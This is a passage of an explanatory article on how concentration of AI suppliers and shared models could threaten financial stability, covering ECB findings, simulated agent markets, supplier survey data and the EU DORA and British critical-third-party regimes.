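| Model uniformity | Institutions take similar positions and react to shocks in the same way |
| Overreliance | Users follow a model blindly, then abandon it as soon as they find an error |
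| Speed | Fast reactions amplify price swings and leave less time to stop a mistake |
| Opacity and concealment | People use AI to hide what they are doing from customers, managers or authorities |
| Malicious uses | Criminals persuade many investors to take a position, then bet against it |
| Hallucinations | Many firms act on false information, then sell when they discover the error |
| Reliance on past data | Models underestimate rare disasters, so firms take too much of the same risk |
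| Untested legal status | A court ruling disables a tool that has few substitutes |
| Inscrutability | A surprise in a model's behaviour starts a run on positions based on its output |

Cecchetti and colleagues link monitoring challenges to all five sources of crisis, concentration and uniformity to four each, and untested legal status and inscrutability to only one each.

The summary, which the researchers edited from a draft by Google's NotebookLM, describes the list as ranked by importance. But in the underlying chapter, the researchers do not say how strong each link is, and they warn that a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four. They also call the list speculative and incomplete.

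### Where opacity enters

Opacity matters more than inscrutability's last place might suggest, because it also largely causes the monitoring challenges at the top. A provider may not fully understand its own system, a bank may be unable to tell whether an agent is doing what the bank intended, and a supervisor may be unable to check whether either is following the rules. In this analysis, opacity mostly hides dangers that have other causes.

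The researchers compare this with the insurer AIG in 2008. AIG had contracts with firms across much of the financial system, but even those firms could not see most of its exposures. When AIG got into difficulty, they all hurried to close their positions.

Opacity can start a crisis directly when users discover a flaw it had hidden. Suppose 50 funds each hold €20 million of a bond on the advice of one model, and the market can absorb €100 million of sales a day without a large fall in price. The funds could all sell at close to the normal price if they lost faith in the bond at different times over a year. But if they learned of a flaw in the model on the same morning, they would try to sell €1 billion at once, ten times what the market can absorb in a day.

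Psychological research makes this more plausible. Cecchetti and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed AI advice against their own interests, and others in which people abandoned an algorithm more readily than a human adviser after seeing it make a mistake. Trust could therefore stay too high for a long time and then collapse.

The researchers leave non-determinism off the list. They mention that a language model can give different answers to the same query, but treat this as one way it differs from a traditional algorithm. The omission is reasonable for independent errors, which average out over many users, as the variance formula showed. But variable answers also make faults harder to detect, so non-determinism arguably belongs under monitoring challenges.

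Shared suppliers can cause widespread damage without opacity or non-determinism. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair each one by hand. The researchers use the outage to illustrate a lack of substitutes.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Most large financial firms now use AI. In May 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) said European financial companies were "in the early stages" of adopting it (Cyprus Mail, *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says*, 2024). By October 2026 nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks were using generative AI (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). In Britain, over 75 per cent of financial firms were using AI, up from 58 per cent two years earlier, according to an official quoted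 in Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025).

The British figures come from surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which also asked about suppliers. In the 2024 survey, the top three model suppliers made up 44 per cent of all those that firms named, up from 18 per cent in 2022. For cloud computing, the top three made up 73 per cent. Some 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, which the regulators attributed largely to models bought from outside. Concentration and opacity therefore tend to occur together, because a firm usually knows less about a model it bought than one it built.

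These shares show how often firms named a supplier, but not how much they depend on it. A bank that uses one provider to summarise meetings and another to approve loans would name each once, although only a failure of the second could stop it from lending. The survey covered older forms of machine learning as well as generative AI.

Cecchetti and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT has over 60 per cent of generative AI subscriptions, but that does not show what banks use. They also point out that financial firms used the same tools long before language models. The top four suppliers of risk-management systems have more than half of the market for them, and risk managers learned the same theory from the same textbooks.

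A bank can reduce its dependence by building its own tools, but an in-house tool may still send requests to a provider's model. Running an open model avoids this, though Cecchetti and colleagues warn that decentralised models may escape supervision and create unpredictable exposures.

Supervisors are also customers of AI providers. Officials, including Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve, have described in speeches how public authorities buy ready-made models and adapt them for internal use. If a supervisor's model has the same blind spot as the banks' models, the supervisor may miss the same problem as the banks.

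### The ECB's assessment of November 2026

The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which drew on recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research. Its main finding on suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), is that institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks.

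For example, one bank might use a provider's model to detect fraud while another uses it to assess borrowers. An outage at the provider would stop both systems, and a faulty update could make the first bank miss fraud and the second misjudge loans in the same week. A supervisor who looked only at the two products would not see this connection.

Banks can also be exposed through their customers. If a bank lends to companies that depend on the same provider it does, an outage could disrupt the bank's services and its borrowers' income at the same time. The ECB paper includes an indicator of companies' exposure to AI-related opportunities and risks. By this measure, a sizeable share of companies were exposed, mainly in information technology and finance.

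The evidence on adoption is stronger than the evidence on dependence. About 20 per cent of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, roughly 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. This is consistent with the ESRB report, which gives 13 per cent for 2024 and 8 per cent for 2023. But these figures count a company as a user whether it relies on AI for every decision or has only tried one tool, and they don't show which provider it uses.

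The ECB paper also uses Anthropic's index of activity on Claude.ai, where automation accounted for 39 per cent of task-oriented interactions in August 2025, up from 27 per cent in January. This suggests people are handing over more tasks entirely, which leaves fewer chances to catch an error. However, the index covers one company's product and all kinds of users, so it is weak evidence about banks. EconoTimes reports that the paper warns against comparing the surveys directly, because they use different definitions, populations and questions.

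According to EconoTimes, the paper recommends that authorities collect better data on how firms use AI, watch critical providers more closely, update market safeguards and strengthen supervisors' capabilities. Earlier, *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024) warned that concentrated suppliers could become too big to fail, and that widespread adoption could increase herding, where investors all move in the same direction. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reached similar conclusions that year. According to Altiorem's summary of *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, the Board's main concerns included dependence on outside providers, correlated markets and cyberattacks.

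### Markets run by simulated agents

Because surveys cannot show how AI agents would behave in a panic, ECB researchers placed two kinds of agent in simulated financial environments, as described in Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. Some agents learned from their own gains and losses through reinforcement learning, while others were language models given identical written instructions.

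In certain scenarios, some of the reinforcement-learning agents acted together in what resembled a bank run. The researchers linked this partly to the agents avoiding choices that had gone badly before.

An invented example shows how such avoidance can last. Suppose an agent can withdraw its money and earn 3, or stay invested. Staying earns 6 in nine rounds out of ten and loses 10 in the other, an average of 4.4, so it is the better choice. The agent keeps an estimate of what staying is worth and moves it halfway towards each new result. If the estimate is 5 and a loss of 10 follows, the new estimate is

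$$5 + 0.5\,(-10-5) = -2.5$$

This estimate is lower than 3, so the agent withdraws from then on and never sees the good results that would correct it. To raise the estimate above 3, the agent would need to try staying invested again at random and succeed twice in a row.

One cautious agent does little harm, but a thousand agents that suffer the same loss can all learn to withdraw. In a real run, each withdrawal makes staying riskier for everybody else.

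The language-model agents were less coordinated but harder to predict. They often formed different assumptions about the market, especially when economic uncertainty was moderate. The researchers thought these differences could also cause instability.

The effect of variable answers on a market depends on the number and size of the agents. Suppose each agent independently has a 30 per cent chance of selling. With 1,000 agents of equal size, the share that sells has a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points, so the market as a whole is easy to predict. With five large agents, the standard deviation is about 20 points, and four agents could sell in one run and none in another. Variable answers therefore protect against herding in a market with many small participants, but can move prices where a few large institutions dominate.

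The protection would also weaken if something affected all the agents together. An update to the shared model might raise every agent's chance of selling from 30 to 50 per cent. Their decisions would still differ, but total sales would rise by two-thirds.

These results are better evidence of what agents could do than of how likely a crisis is. Real trading firms limit their positions, and exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall. The ECB researchers say such safeguards could be important. Few AI systems control large sums without supervision. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said on 30 September 2026 that most current uses in finance involve limited autonomy. The Brussels Times reports that she also saw agents beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

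### What EU law requires

Financial supervisors have no general authority over AI companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives supervisors some influence through the banks, insurers and investment firms that buy technology.

Each firm must keep a register of its information technology service contracts and give it to its supervisor. The register shows which contracts support critical or important functions and lists the main subcontractors behind those services. If a bank's customer-service vendor relies on OpenAI for such a function, the register should list OpenAI even though the bank has no contract with it.

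The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

One of the three authorities then oversees each critical supplier. It can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with the authority's requests faces daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but as a last resort national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the supplier.

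The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. It named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities update the list every year and could add an AI laboratory if enough firms came to rely on it for critical functions.

Designating cloud companies as critical suppliers closes part of the gap. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon, the overseer could ask Amazon how it runs the service, but would have much less power to learn how Anthropic trained the model or why an update changed its answers. A bank that buys the same model directly from Anthropic is not buying from a designated supplier.

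DORA also requires an exit plan for each service that supports a critical or important function. The bank must document how it would move to another supplier or bring the work in-house, and must test the plan. As with failover, a plan that works for one bank may not work for all of them at once. Supervisors can notice this more easily than a single bank can, because they can ask how many banks have named the same backup.

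### The British regime

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, usually on the regulators' recommendation, if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then make rules for the services the supplier provides to financial firms.

Those rules took effect in January 2025. A designated company must identify its own important suppliers, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and its customers. The regulators can impose binding requirements directly on the designated company, which they cannot do under DORA.

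The regime has no effect until the Treasury designates companies to be regulated. By January 2026, a year after the rules began, the Treasury had not designated any companies, including AI laboratories. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers.

### Would the rules catch a silent loss of quality?

The rules work well for outages. When a service stops, the bank knows at once, can start its exit plan and must report the incident if it is serious enough. Supervisors could use the registers to see who else was likely to be affected on a day such as 3 September 2026, when several AI services failed.

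A gradual loss of quality is harder for firms to report than an outage. DORA's definition of an incident is broad enough to include an unplanned fault that harms a firm's services, even if the supplier's system stays online. But the firm has to detect the fault before it can report it, and with only a few hundred tests, a bank will usually miss a small fall in the success rate.

Reporting thresholds create a further gap because firms must report only major incidents. Firms identify these by measures such as the number of clients affected, the incident's duration and the economic damage. If 30 banks each had a small increase in wrong answers, they might all fall below the threshold even if the total harm was large.

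Contracts could help reveal faults in a shared model. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to set precise quantitative and qualitative targets for the supplier's performance. An availability target would not have revealed the faults at Anthropic in August 2025, because the servers kept returning responses. A bank could also require a minimum score on a fixed set of tasks and notice of any change to the model's weights or serving stack. A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get such terms from a large provider.

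If the authorities had designated an AI provider, an overseer could demand the routing records and change logs that customers cannot see. These would help explain a fault once somebody suspected it. To detect faults earlier, a supervisor could run the cheap hourly checks that researchers have developed for commercial endpoints and tell every bank on the register when the answers changed, although DORA does not require this.

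### How much harm has there been?

The case for worrying about shared AI providers rests mostly on reasoning and on failures that did not involve generative AI. These include AIG's collapse, CrowdStrike's update and the flash crash of May 2010, when high-speed trading helped cause a sudden fall in the price of American stock futures. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered.

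Bank incident data do not show a growing crisis either. *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (CNA, 2026) reports that malicious actions caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and that most of those had little impact. Around a fifth of cyber incidents began at outside providers. This supports the concern about suppliers, but the figure covers all information technology and does not separate out AI models.

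Large providers can also make banks safer. The ECB noted that these providers often have early access to the AI models best at cybersecurity, and the expertise to use them. A bank that leaves a large provider to reduce concentration might end up with a provider that is easier to attack.

Cecchetti and colleagues dispute the argument that AI may make financial markets more efficient because it processes information better than humans. They say this works only if markets are perfect, which they are not. But they accept that AI may help firms manage risk and prepare for rare events. Investment funds that advertise their use of AI have performed no better or worse than their competitors, so the benefits and dangers are not obvious yet.

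The lack of a crisis is weak evidence of safety, because generative AI has been widespread for only a few years. If AI-related financial crises occurred at random about once every 20 years, there would be an 86 per cent chance of seeing none in the first three years. Three years without a crisis would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate higher than about one a year. Banks have also used the technology mainly in limited roles, so the record would be a poor guide to the risks of agents that trade or lend by themselves.

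Cecchetti and colleagues want new rules phased in flexibly, since acting too early could hold back useful products and waiting too long could make the risks harder to control. Better registers and routine checks on shared models would cost relatively little and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. More expensive measures, such as making banks hold extra capital against AI risks, need stronger evidence than supervisors have so far.
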